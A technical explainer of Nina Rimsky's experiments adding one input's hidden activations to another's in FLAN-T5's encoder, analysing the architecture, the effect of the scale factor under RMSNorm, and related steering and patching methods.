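# Adding one input's hidden activations to another's in a transformer encoder

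## Encoders, hidden activations and the question behind the experiment

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer turns a text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists through a series of similar layers, and produces new text from the result. The intermediate lists are the network's hidden activations. Researchers can record these activations while the network runs, and can also change them partway through to see how the output changes.

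Nina Rimsky (2023) described an experiment of this second kind in *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5*. FLAN-T5 is a family of fairly small language models from Google. Rimsky took the hidden activations that one text produced, added them to the activations of another text, and ran the rest of the network on the result. When one input was about winning a poetry competition and the other about breaking a leg, the output mentioned pain, surprise and "a sense of triumph". She got the idea from earlier work on steering GPT-2-XL. She wanted to find out how far higher-level concepts combine linearly inside a language model or, loosely, whether adding the numbers for two ideas gives the numbers for both ideas together.

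Whether her outputs support that depends a good deal on what the numbers are and what the network does with them afterwards, so this section describes the architecture first.

### One sentence through the encoder

FLAN-T5 takes its design from T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5 as a model that treats every language task as turning input text into output text. T5 has an encoder, which processes the whole input at once, and a decoder, which then writes the output one token at a time.

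One of Rimsky's inputs is "How would someone feel in this situation: Breaking a leg". A tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 32,000. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector of 768 numbers in the base-sized model. The sentence is now a row of vectors, one per token position, and it keeps that shape throughout the encoder.

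The row passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has two steps. The attention step lets positions exchange information: for every position it computes a weighted average over vectors derived from all positions, with weights that depend on the content of the vectors. The feed-forward step is a small network that works on each position separately. Neither step replaces the vector it starts from. Each computes an update and adds it. If h is the vector at some position when it enters a block, the block does this:

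u = h + Attention(RMSNorm(h))

h′ = u + FeedForward(RMSNorm(u))

(The attention step also uses the normalized vectors at the other positions, which the first line omits.) The residual stream is the running vector at a position, from the embedding to the last block. In a twelve-block encoder, its final value is the embedding plus 24 updates, two from each block. Rimsky adds one text's activations to another's in this stream, so her addition enters the next block as one more update would.

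RMSNorm, in both lines above, is a rescaling step. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight:

RMSNorm(h)ₖ = gₖ · hₖ / √(mean of the squared entries + ε)

Here gₖ is the learned weight for coordinate k, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With all weights at 1, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54 and comes out as (0.85, 1.13), as does (30, 40). The step discards length and, apart from the effect of the learned weights, keeps direction. This matters a great deal when activations are multiplied by ten. Many transformers use a version that also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset. Raffel and colleagues dropped the offset, and the documentation of OneFlow, a deep-learning library, confirms that T5's version "only scales and doesn't shift".

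In T5, normalization sits outside the residual path. Each attention or feed-forward step receives a normalized copy of the stream, while the stream itself keeps whatever length it has reached. T5 normalizes the stream directly only after the last block. The description in the T5 paper does not mention this final normalization, but the released code includes it, and Hugging Face's *modeling t5*, the most widely used implementation, loads its weights under the name "final_layer_norm".

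### Where the word order goes

Attention as described so far does not depend on the order of the tokens, because a weighted average over a set of vectors is the same however the set is shuffled. A transformer therefore needs a separate signal for position. The original transformer added a position vector to each token's embedding, so the residual stream included from the start a component that encodes the token's position.

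T5 instead encodes position in the attention scores. When an attention step scores how much position i should draw on position j, the model adds a single learned number that depends only on the distance and direction from i to j. Raffel and colleagues used 32 such numbers for each attention head (one of several attention computations that run in parallel within a step). Each number covers a range of distances. The ranges widen up to 128 tokens, beyond which all distances count as the same. Every block uses the same set of numbers.

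T5 adds no position vector to the stream, so the token "leg" starts with the same vector whether it comes third or thirtieth. Later vectors can still depend on word order, because the attention weights do. The lack of position vectors is convenient for an experiment that sums two texts position by position. In the original transformer design, the sum would contain two copies of each position vector, an artefact that has nothing to do with concepts.

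### From the encoder to the written answer

After the last block and the final normalization, the encoder outputs one vector per input token. These vectors are the only information about the input that the decoder receives.

The decoder is a second stack of blocks, built much like the first, but with an extra step in each block called cross-attention. At each position in the text that the decoder is writing, cross-attention computes a weighted average over vectors derived from the encoder's final output and adds the result to the decoder's residual stream. The last decoder block feeds a layer that assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The system picks a token, appends it to the output, and runs the decoder again, repeating this until it picks an end marker.

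Anything Rimsky changes in the encoder can therefore affect the answer only through the encoder's final vectors, which reach the decoder by cross-attention. The decoder's weights don't change. If the decoder writes a fluent sentence about triumph and pain, it does so from encoder vectors that no single input text produced.

### What each position can hold

The encoder and the decoder differ in which positions can exchange information. Raffel and colleagues describe this in terms of a mask, a rule that sets some attention weights to zero. The encoder uses a fully visible mask, which zeroes nothing, so each position can draw on all the others. The decoder uses a causal mask in its self-attention, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. Without the causal mask, the decoder could copy the next word during training instead of learning to predict it.

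In the example sentence, the vector at "How" can take in information from "leg" in each of the first nine encoder blocks, starting with the first. A decoder-only model, the design behind the GPT series, has a single stack with a causal mask throughout. Its vector at "How" contains nothing about the leg at any depth, because "leg" comes later. Only the positions at the end of a prompt can reflect all of it. Raffel and colleagues regard this as a drawback when the full input is available in advance, because the causal mask unnecessarily limits the model's representation of that input.

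Two texts rarely line up word for word, so if the vector at position twelve held only the meaning of the twelfth token, adding two texts' activations would produce unrelated word pairs. In an encoder, that vector may also hold information about the whole sentence, which makes encoders better suited to adding activations than they might first appear. The attention mask permits this mixing but does not enforce it, so how much sentence-level meaning each position carries at a given block has to be measured.

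### FLAN-T5 in two sizes

FLAN-T5 is a version of T5 finetuned on instructions. According to *Models*, the list of checkpoints in Google's T5X code base, its makers started from T5 version 1.1, which has a different feed-forward step and other small changes, and trained it for another 100,000 steps on ordinary text continuation before finetuning it. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) gives the number of instruction tasks as 1,836 and lists five model sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

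Rimsky used the two smallest models. She finetuned the small model, with 80 million parameters, to list the ingredients of a named dish, and the base model, with 250 million, to describe how a person would feel in a given situation. She did this extra finetuning because small models often get a task wrong without it, and wrong answers would have made the results harder to interpret. Her concern seems fair, since in *The Flan Collection* (2023), a study of how to build such instruction data, the small T5 was the only size whose performance on unfamiliar tasks peaked before the full set of finetuning tasks was in use.

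The base model has 12 blocks in its encoder and 12 in its decoder. The small model has 8 and 8, although the T5 paper gives 6 and 6 for "small". In *model architecture is not aligned with "google/flan-t5-small"*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, rrison compared the paper's figures with Google's released configuration, which has 8 blocks on each side and 6 attention heads. Another user, petermca, thought the 8 and the 6 had been mixed up and proposed swapping them in *Update config.json for flan-t5-small*, because 6 heads do not divide a width of 512 evenly. The division does not have to be even, since the configuration sets the size of each head separately. Rimsky's labels match the released configuration, with "4/8" and "8/8" for places in the small encoder and "9/12" and "11/12" for places in the base one.

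When asked why she worked on an encoder, which GPT-style models don't have, Rimsky said that FLAN-T5 is easy to finetune on instructions and that she wanted to try a different architecture from the one in the GPT-2-XL work.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Rimsky's question belongs to a larger debate about how networks store what they compute. The central claim is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its current popularity to Elhage and colleagues, who formulated it in 2022 as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space.

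The standard illustration comes from word embeddings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model stores "man" as (1, 0), "woman" as (1, 2) and "king" as (4, 0). The step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 2). If gender is a direction, adding the same step to "king" should give a vector, here (4, 2), close to the one for "queen". In real embeddings this works some of the time. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, got 75% of analogies right on one test set and fewer than 30% on a larger, more varied one.

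The king and queen example concerns a difference between two vectors. Rimsky's experiment needs something a little stronger, and Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, are helpful here because they pull apart claims that usually travel under one name. One claim is that a relation corresponds to a constant offset, as with gender above. Another is that a simple linear formula can read a property off the activations. A third, the additive version, is that an activation is itself a sum of feature directions:

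h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where each W is the direction for one feature, each x is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Let the poetry text produce b + 3·W(triumph) at some position, and the broken leg b + 2·W(pain), again with invented strengths. Their sum is 2b + 3·W(triumph) + 2·W(pain). Both features are there at their full strength, and the only oddity is the doubled constant. If hidden activations really have this form, adding two of them should give a vector that represents both contents, and Rimsky's procedure is a natural way to look for it.

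The additive version describes only the vector at the moment of addition, not what the remaining blocks do with it. Each block adds an update to the residual stream, but the feed-forward step and the normalization make that update a nonlinear function of the stream. For this reason, Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects to the common description of the stream as linear. A vector added at one block changes every later update in ways that no simple formula predicts, so the blocks' response to a sum of vectors can't be found by adding their responses to each one. Hewitt accepts that additive interventions often work anyway, and suspects that training with residual connections favours functions that use the additive flow. This view seems right, and it implies that a sensible blend from FLAN-T5 would depend on what the model learned and could not be derived from its architecture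 alone.

There is also direct evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that networks represent all features as directions. Lee and colleagues list several exceptions, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Adding two points on a circle centred on zero gives a vector that points midway between them, so "Monday" plus "Wednesday" would be closer to "Tuesday" than to a representation of both days. The weak form, which holds that networks represent some features as directions, has plenty of support and is nearly impossible to refute.

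For this reason Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data. Their best example of why the feature matters is a network trained on the board game Othello, whose activations looked linear or nonlinear depending on how the stones were described. Linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to the activations, distinguished "my" stones from "yours" with 99% accuracy, but black stones from white with only 62–75%.

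Rimsky's experiment does fairly well on the first two items in that list. The models are two finetuned versions of FLAN-T5, and the place is the output of a numbered encoder block. That combination is of some interest because no T5 model appears among the studies that Lee and colleagues tabulate, and the best-known theoretical results in favour of linearity apply only to the last layer before a model's output. The data are a small set of paired prompts. The features are the weakest part, because the experiment doesn't define "higher-level concepts" such as triumph or injury beyond what a reader recognizes in the model's answer.

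## The procedure, step by step

Rimsky runs the same encoder on two texts. One is the base input, whose run she modifies. The other is the mixing input, which supplies the activations that she adds. She runs the mixing input as far as some block l and stores the vectors in the residual stream at that point. She then runs the base input to the same block, adds the stored vectors to the ones already there, and lets the remaining blocks work on the sums. At each position i, the addition is

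h′ᵢ = hᵢ(base) + α · hᵢ(mix)

where both vectors on the right come from the output of block l. The number α is the scale factor, which sets how strongly the mixing input counts, so "1.5x" in Rimsky's results means α = 1.5. For an encoder with L blocks, the whole procedure looks like this in pseudocode:

```
h_mix  = run_blocks(embed(mixing_input), first=1, last=l)
h_base = run_blocks(embed(base_input),   first=1, last=l)

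h = h_base + alpha * align(h_mix, h_base)    # once, at this block only

h = run_blocks(h, first=l+1, last=L)
answer = decode(final_norm(h))
```

The encoder finishes before the decoder writes its first token, so the decoder works from the same modified vectors for the whole answer.

In *Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5*, Rimsky added the activations just once, to the output of the chosen block. She clarified this for a reader who asked whether she repeated the addition after every later block. "Output" here seems to mean the full residual stream. In a follow-up on a decoder-only model, *Activation adding experiments with llama-7b* (2023), she instead used the attention values alone, which she contrasted with the output of a whole block, which includes the results of both the attention and feed-forward steps.

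### What a replicator has to decide

Rimsky's write-up doesn't fully specify the `align` step in the pseudocode. It links to a notebook with the code, but the text doesn't explain how to match positions or handle inputs of different lengths, and it gives no decoding settings. Her GitHub repository *LM-exp* (`nrimsky/LM-exp`) collects her experiments from the same summer. Its overview lists a folder for activation additions from single forward passes but has no entry for FLAN-T5.

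The poetry and broken-leg inputs show why the matching rule matters. Both open with "How would someone feel in this situation:". Suppose, for simplicity, that each word, the colon and the marker that ends a T5 input take one token each. The poetry input then has 13 positions and the broken-leg input 12. They agree for the first eight, and after that the pairing depends on whether the starts or the ends line up:

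| Base position | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base token | : | Winning | a | poetry | competition | end marker |
| Mixing token, starts lined up | : | Breaking | a | leg | end marker | none |
| Mixing token, ends lined up | situation | : | Breaking | a | leg | end marker |

Lining up the starts adds the vector at "leg" to the vector at "poetry". Lining up the ends adds it to the vector at "competition", which is arguably a better match, but shifts the whole opening question by one position, so the vector at "How" is added to the one at "would". Lining up the starts is simpler, and probably what most programmers would try first.

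Numerical libraries normally give an error when adding an array of 12 rows to one of 13, so Rimsky's code must handle the difference somehow. The usual method is padding, which adds dummy tokens to the shorter text until the lengths match. According to the tf-transformers library's documentation, T5's encoder accepts padding on either side, so padding alone doesn't determine whether the texts line up at their starts or their ends.

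Padding can also affect the result. In common implementations, a mask stops real tokens from attending to padding tokens, but padding tokens can still attend to real ones. After nine blocks, a padding position at the end of the broken-leg input may well hold information about the leg, and adding its vector to the poetry input's end marker would add that information at one more position. Making up the difference in length with zero vectors after extraction would avoid this.

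A mixing input longer than the base input causes a worse problem. Rimsky has several such pairs, including a chess tournament as base and a skateboarding fall as mixing input. If the base run keeps its mask, the surplus mixing vectors are added at dummy positions and never reach the decoder. If it doesn't, the decoder can directly read those vectors, which contain hardly any base content. The answer could then mention both situations even though no position combined them, which would undermine the interpretation Rimsky wants to test.

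Some software details can also cause mistakes. Rimsky counts blocks from one, but most code counts from zero. At block 12/12, the final normalization can undo a large α's effect on the activation vectors' length only if the addition comes before it. In Hugging Face's implementation of T5, only the first encoder block stores the learned numbers for relative position. It uses them to compute adjustments to the attention scores, which it passes to the later blocks. If a replicator splits the encoder and restarts it at block 10 without passing on those adjustments, the last three blocks ignore word order and no error message appears.

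### The shared opening question

In all of Rimsky's published pairs, the two inputs begin with the same question or instruction. Within such a shared opening, one can split each vector into a part common to both runs and a part specific to one text:

hᵢ(base) = sᵢ + pᵢ  and  hᵢ(mix) = sᵢ + qᵢ

Here s might include the word itself and the task, p whatever the position has absorbed about the poetry competition, and q whatever it has absorbed about the leg. If the starts line up, the sum is

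h′ᵢ = (1 + α)sᵢ + pᵢ + αqᵢ

At α = 1, the common part doubles and each specific part keeps its original strength. This should help the model stay on task, because every addition reinforces the instruction to describe feelings.

In a decoder-only model, the causal mask would make p and q zero throughout the shared opening. Adding the vectors there would only lengthen them, and the next normalization would cancel most of the added length. In an encoder, the two situations can combine at the opening's eight positions without any clash between words. Whether they do depends on how much p and q hold after block 9, which Rimsky didn't measure.

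### The two finetuned models

Rimsky used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to generate the training data for both the recipe model and the feelings model. Each example pairs an input with a target answer. One recipe example asks for the ingredients of Cajun fried chicken, and its target lists them, from chicken and buttermilk to salt and pepper. One feelings example describes someone who loses track of time at a pottery wheel, and its target begins with "Relaxation and contentment".

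Training on such pairs normally uses teacher forcing, the method Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives for T5. The encoder receives the input, the decoder receives the target answer shifted by one place, and training raises the probability of the correct next token at each position. This training doesn't include any summed activations. Rimsky doesn't give the number of examples or the length of training.

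She chose these two tasks because they seemed suited to mixing. Hybrid recipes and mixed descriptions of feelings are both well-defined and easy to recognize, so the choice was a sensible way to get interpretable outputs from such small models. But these tasks also make mixtures easy to produce. An ingredient list is still valid when it combines items from two dishes, and many of the feelings model's ordinary answers already include three emotions. A task that required more coherent answers, such as writing a short story, would have been a harder test.

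### Winning a poetry competition and breaking a leg

Rimsky's main example uses the feelings model at block 9 of 12. After that block, the broken-leg run has 12 vectors (on the simplified token count above). She multiplies them by α and adds them to the 13 vectors of the poetry run. Blocks 10, 11 and 12 then update the combined stream six more times before the final normalization and the decoder.

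The table gives the answers without their opening words, such as "The person would likely feel":

| Input and scale factor | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Poetry competition alone | elated, proud, and elated for their talent and hard work paying off |
| Broken leg added at 0.1x | the same answer, word for word |
| Broken leg added at 1x | pain, surprise, and a sense of triumph for overcoming a challenging physical and mental challenge |
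| Broken leg added at 1.5x | devastated, upset, and a bit scared |
| Broken leg added at 10x | pain, shock, and determination to get back to the proper care |
| Broken leg alone | pain, shock, and a sense of loss for the broken leg |

Rimsky's case rests mainly on the answer at 1x, where the two inputs have equal weight. "Pain" also appears in the answer for the broken leg alone. "Triumph" appears in neither unmodified answer, though it clearly suits the competition better than the injury. The phrase about a physical and mental challenge combines the two into a new situation, in which someone has overcome something painful. Neither input describes that situation, and the answer could have listed feelings from each input without it. This single output is a good example of what Rimsky was looking for.

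The other rows are harder to interpret. At 1.5x, both the triumph and the pain are gone, and nothing in the answer points to a competition. All three feelings are new, although they fit an injury well enough. At 10x, the answer starts exactly like the one for the broken leg alone, then replaces the sense of loss with determination. This change could come from the ambitious poet, but it could just as well come from a small disturbance that pushed the decoder toward another common ending, and one output isn't enough to tell which.

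How much can be inferred from the wording also depends on how the decoder picks its tokens. If it drew them at random in proportion to their probabilities, two runs with identical activations could give different answers, and some of the differences in the table would be noise. Rimsky probably used a deterministic method, such as always taking the most probable token. The output at 0.1x repeats a 17-word sentence exactly, which random draws would rarely do, and most of her other outputs at 0.1x also match their base answers exactly. If the method was deterministic, the addition caused the changes, but each answer shows only the model's top choice and not how close the alternatives were.

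### Adding a difference instead of a whole text

The GPT-2-XL work that gave Rimsky the idea adds activations in a different way. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, call their method activation addition, or ActAdd. It starts from a contrast pair, which consists of one prompt with the property they want, such as "Love", and one with its opposite or its absence, such as "Hate". They pad the pair to equal length, run both through the model, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference is a steering vector, a vector that someone adds to activations in order to change a model's output in a chosen way. With c as the strength, the result is

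h′ = h(prompt) + c · (h(Love) − h(Hate))

Unmodified GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the steering vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When a wedding vector was added at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

Subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share. If activations are sums of feature directions plus a constant, the constant cancels, as does anything the model computes for every short prompt. Rimsky subtracts nothing, so she adds the constant along with everything else about the second text, including its grammar and its question. In the blog post that preceded the paper, Turner's team reported that adding "Love" alone gave rather unloving completions, and that subtracting even a blank space helped. Rimsky may not need subtraction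 because her two texts have the same form, so besides the broken leg, she mostly adds more of the question already in the base input.

Rimsky could still have subtracted the activations for a dull situation, such as sitting at a desk, from those for the broken leg before adding the result. This would have kept the shared question at its normal strength and added only what is specific to the injury. If the 1x answer still combined triumph with pain, the extra weight on the question could not be the cause. Rimsky's post doesn't include this simple check.

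The methods also differ in where they add the vectors. Turner and colleagues let the user choose the starting position, and IBM's *Activation Addition (ActAdd)*, the guide to a later implementation, gives 1 as the default. In GPT-2-XL, position 0 holds a start marker whose vector can't depend on later text, so it is the same for both prompts of a pair and the difference is zero. A short pair therefore changes only a few positions near the front of the prompt. This helps because the last position of a prompt has to produce the first word of the answer. When Turner's team added a wedding vector at the end, the completions mentioned weddings a little more often but lost their coherence. An encoder has no position that must produce the next word, so it is probably safer for Rimsky to add vectors along the whole text.

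Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues avoid the matching problem in a later paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024). Their steering vector is the average difference in activations over many pairs of examples. They add it at every position after the user's prompt, so words in one text don't have to be matched with words in another. An average over many examples can represent a general behaviour, such as making up facts, but not a particular situation, such as a broken leg.

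### A dispute over novelty

Some readers of the GPT-2-XL post doubted that the method was new. One pointed to task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts differences between a model's weights before and after finetuning. Turner replied that his team's work was very different because it changes activations while the model runs, without finetuning or changing the weights.

Another reader then made a broader version of the objection. This reader argued that all steering methods find a direction, either by learning it or by simple averaging, and then apply it to the activations or the weights. The reader saw them as variations on one idea, which researchers had already explored at length, mostly in vision models. In the reader's view, the post had adapted this idea to a use that interested its authors, and its phrase "a new way of interacting with LLMs" could mislead people. Turner thanked the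 reader and expected the comment to improve the forthcoming paper.

Turner and colleagues credit earlier researchers with adding a "smile" direction to image models, and Subramani and colleagues with steering vectors for language models, which required a separate optimization for each vector. Their own, fairly precise claim is that they compute the vector directly from a pair of prompts. The critic was right that the method resembles earlier ones, and this narrower claim is the better one. The dispute has little bearing on Rimsky's question, because an old technique can still provide new evidence about how a particular model represents concepts.

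### Replacing activations instead of adding them

Activation patching is another closely related method, in which a researcher runs a model on two texts and replaces some activations in one run with those from the other, so that h′ᵢ = hᵢ(mix) at the chosen positions. Researchers usually do this to find where a network holds a piece of information. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If replacing the vectors at the landmark's name with those for the Colosseum changes the answer to "Rome", those vectors carried information about which landmark it was.

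Replacing the vectors at every position in T5's encoder would be uninformative, because everything after the replacement depends only on the new vectors and the model would write the answer for the other input. Patching is informative when it replaces a few positions and leaves the rest alone. Rimsky's addition changes many positions at once and keeps the base input's vectors in the sum, so it is useful for finding blends but gives little evidence of where a blend comes from.

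Patching could fill that gap. After block 9, one could replace the activations at only the eight positions of the shared question in the poetry run with those from the broken-leg run, then read the answer. If the answer changed to pain, those positions would contain much information about the whole situation, and adding them would combine one situation with another. If the answer was still about the competition, the blend at 1x would more likely depend on the later positions, where the activations for "leg" may have been added to those for "poetry". Rimsky reported no run of this kind.

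## What the scale factor does

Patching discards the base vectors, whereas Rimsky's procedure keeps them, and α sets how much they still contribute to the mixture. In T5, a normalization step removes the stream's length before any block or the decoder uses it. Multiplying the mixing vectors by ten can therefore only change the proportions of the mixture and, if more blocks follow, how much those blocks contribute, so "10x" does not mean ten times as much broken leg.

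The following is inferred from the architecture. Rimsky published the model's answers but no measurements of the vectors, so the answers at high α are the only available test of this explanation.

### Adding after the last block

The simplest place to add is after the last encoder block, at 12/12 in the base model or 8/8 in the small one. Only the final normalization then stands between the sum and the decoder. As Zhang and Sennrich showed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), RMSNorm gives the same output when its input is multiplied by any positive factor. Rimsky's sum can be rewritten so that such a factor appears in front:

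h(base) + α · h(mix) = (1 + α) · [(1 − w) · h(base) + w · h(mix)],  with w = α / (1 + α)

The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of the two vectors, and the normalization removes the factor 1 + α. The decoder therefore receives exactly what it would if Rimsky had averaged the vectors with weight w on the mixing input.

| Scale factor α | Weight on the mixing input, α/(1+α) | Weight on the base input, 1/(1+α) |
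|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Increasing the scale factor from 1x to 1.5x raises the weight by 0.10, slightly more than increasing it from 10x to 100x does. Rimsky's published runs leave two wide gaps in the weights tested, from 0.09 to 0.50 and from 0.60 to 0.91. A run at 3x would have fallen in the second gap, with a weight of 0.75.

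In a two-dimensional example, the poetry competition is (1, 0), the broken leg is (0, 1), and the normalization's learned weights are all 1. At 1x, the sum is (1, 1) and the average is (0.5, 0.5), and both reach the decoder as (1, 1) after normalization. At 10x, the sum is (1, 10) and the average is (0.09, 0.91), and both normalize to (0.14, 1.41). The poetry vector alone would normalize to (1.41, 0), so an even mixture gives the decoder each idea at about 71% of the strength it has alone. The additive picture of activations, in which a sum contains both sets of features at full strength, holds only until the next normalization.

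The equality holds only if the small constant in the denominator is negligible, which it is for vectors of ordinary length, and if the addition comes before the final normalization. If the addition comes afterward, nothing removes the extra length, and at 10x the decoder's cross-attention receives vectors up to eleven times their usual length. The learned weights don't affect the equality because they are the same for every input.

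The scale factor α only affects base positions that have a mixing vector. If the mixing input is shorter than the base input, the leftover positions keep their base vectors, which reach the decoder at full strength after normalization, even at 100x.

### Vectors of unequal length

The table gives the true balance only if the two vectors are equally long. Suppose the broken leg is (0, 3) instead of (0, 1). The sum at 1x is then (1, 3), and three quarters of the mixture's weight lies in the direction of the leg. If r is the mixing vector's length divided by the base vector's, the weight on the mixing direction is

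αr / (1 + αr)

With r = 3, an even mixture needs α = 1/3, and a scale factor of α = 0.1 gives a weight of 0.23, compared with 0.09 when r = 1. Since r can differ between positions, the same α can produce different mixtures.

Measurements on other models suggest that this could matter. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured how much the length of hidden activations varies across texts in seven decoder-only models. Lengths were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of the Llama and Qwen models but varied much more in Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, the first token's vector had an unusual length. Variation was smallest after the last block in all seven models, so the simple table is probably most accurate there. The study did not include a T5 model, but a replicator could check how much lengths vary in T5 by printing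 them.

### When more blocks follow

Nine of Rimsky's twelve published pairs use an earlier block, where adding activations is no longer equivalent to averaging them. The next block reads a normalized copy of the stream, so it computes the same update for the sum as for the average. It then adds this update to the unnormalized stream, which the addition has made longer, so the update has a smaller relative effect.

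In the example at 10x, the stream is (1, 10). If the next step adds an update of (1, 0), the stream becomes (2, 10), which is still 79 degrees from the poetry direction. If Rimsky had averaged the vectors, the same update would have changed (0.09, 0.91) to (1.09, 0.91), which is only 40 degrees from the poetry direction.

This effect also has an exact form. Dividing the whole stream by 1 + α changes nothing that a later normalization passes on, provided that the later updates shrink by the same factor. Write g for the divided stream. It starts as the weighted average from the table, and each later attention or feed-forward step does this:

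g′ = g + 1/(1 + α) · Update(RMSNorm(g))

Assuming again that every position has a partner, adding at an earlier block is therefore the same as averaging there and then running the remaining blocks at 1/(1 + α) of their normal strength. This factor happens to equal the base input's weight in the table. The remaining blocks run at half strength at 1x and at one eleventh of their normal strength at 10x.

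Adding the broken leg's vectors after block 9 with a very large α isn't a clean replacement either. The decoder would receive those vectors almost unprocessed, as if the encoder had only nine blocks. Patching all of them in there would instead let blocks 10 to 12 process them normally.

How much is lost depends on what the remaining blocks would have contributed. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) added concept vectors at layer 28 of 42 in a version of Gemma 2 9B that they had finetuned to detect such additions, then compared the modified run with an unmodified one near the end of the network. If the later layers had only passed the added vector along, the difference between the two runs would still have pointed in that vector's direction. Its cosine similarity with the original vector (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was only 0.44. A single learned linear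 map plus a constant predicted the difference much better, at 0.85 on concepts not used to fit it, so the later layers had changed the added vector's direction in a fairly regular way. If such layers ran at one eleventh of their strength, most of this change would not happen.

The growth of the stream has the opposite effect. Vu and Nguyen (2025) found in *Angular Steering* that activations get longer with depth, as expected when each block adds to what is already there. Their example is Qwen2.5-7B, a decoder-only model. If FLAN-T5 behaves similarly, the stream after an early block is short compared with the updates still to come. For example, if the stream has length 1 after block 1 and the later updates would normally add up to 50, they would still add up to roughly 4.5 at 10x, enough to outweigh the starting vector. The remaining blocks may therefore keep considerable influence after a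 very early addition, despite the small factor.

### The answers at 10x and 100x

*Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5* reports an answer at 10x for each of the twelve pairs. At that scale, the mixing input has a weight of about 0.91, so most of the answers should resemble the mixing answer, and many should be identical to it.

| Where the vectors were added | Pairs | Updates still to come | Mixing answer word for word at 10x |
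|---|---|---|---|
| 4/8 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 9/12 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 11/12 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 8/8 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The three exact matches are the chess tournament with the skateboarding fall, the painting with the fall from a horse, and the ham sandwich with the cheese sandwich. Some of the other nine are very close. For climbing Everest mixed with a trampolining fall, the only change is "pain" in place of "disappointment". None of the twelve answers contains anything that must have come from the base input, such as ham in the sandwich or a circus in the chess answers. The derivation predicts the content of the answers well.

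The formula predicts exact wording less well. It treats 10x as equivalent to 0.1x with the inputs swapped. Yet the output matches the base answer word for word in ten of the twelve pairs at 0.1x, and matches the mixing answer in three at 10x. The weakened later blocks can explain part of this difference. They run at 91% of their normal strength at 0.1x and 9% at 10x, so only the 10x runs lose much processing.

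That explanation fails at 8/8, where no blocks remain but two of the three pairs still miss the mixing answer at 10x. Answer length may explain these misses. The chicken pie and burrito lists have 11 and 12 items, compared with 6 and 7 for the tacos and the spinach pasta used as base inputs. In a longer answer, a small disturbance has more chances to change a word, and every changed word affects the ones after it. In the pair that did match, both lists have eight items. Unequal vector lengths or positions without a partner could also be responsible, and three pairs are too few to tell these causes apart.

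The middle blocks produced no exact matches, which fits the idea that weakened processing pushes the answer away from the mixing answer, but there are only two pairs at those blocks. If the true rate were three in ten, as at the late blocks, both would miss about half the time. Tacos and chicken pie make a better comparison because Rimsky ran this pair at both places in the small model. At 8/8, the 10x answer has nine of the pie's eleven ingredients in their original places. At 4/8, it lists flour twice and stops after eight items, all of them from the pie. This difference is in the expected direction, but it comes from only one pair.

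Rimsky also gave two answers at 10x that aren't in the table, both from mixing an input about banana cake with one about a hiking injury. Both answers are fluent and about pain, even the one from block 1/12, where 22 updates followed. She didn't publish the unmodified answer for the injury input, so neither can be counted as a match or a miss.

The only run at 100x used block 11/12, with learning clowning as the base input and winning a chess tournament as the mixing input. It reproduced the mixing answer exactly, including its ending about "a significant result". At 10x, the ending was "a significant milestone in the sport". The whole 10x answer matches, word for word, what the unmodified model wrote for winning a *prestigious* chess tournament, the base input of another pair. The model seems to give the two endings similar probabilities for any chess victory, so a very small change should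 be enough to switch between them.

The 10x and 100x results also suggest what changed the ending at 10x. Going from 10x to 100x reduces the clowning vector's weight from 0.09 to 0.01 and weakens block 12, the last block, by just as much. If the weakness of block 12 had caused the different ending, weakening it further should have kept that ending or produced a worse one. The usual ending returned at 100x, so the small amount of the clowning vector left at 10x is the more likely cause.

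The model stays fluent after a hundredfold addition, although steering at high strength often ruins the text. In one example from *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025), constant steering makes the model repeat "Since". Most steering vectors are differences between activations or learned feature directions, and adding a large multiple of one moves the residual stream to where no ordinary text would put it. Rimsky instead adds the activations of a real text, so as α grows, the sum's direction approaches that of a vector the encoder itself produced.

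### Restoring the length or rotating

Later researchers have tried to control length directly. Xie, working with two sizes of Gemma 2, describes rescaling each activation after the addition so that it has the same length as before:

h″ = h′ · |h| / |h′|

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the sum and |h| is the length of h. The stated purpose is to avoid distortions in later layers. In Rimsky's experiment, applying this step after the last block would change nothing, because the final normalization has the same effect. Applying it after block 9 would restore blocks 10 to 12 to roughly their usual strength, and a 10x run would come much closer to patching.

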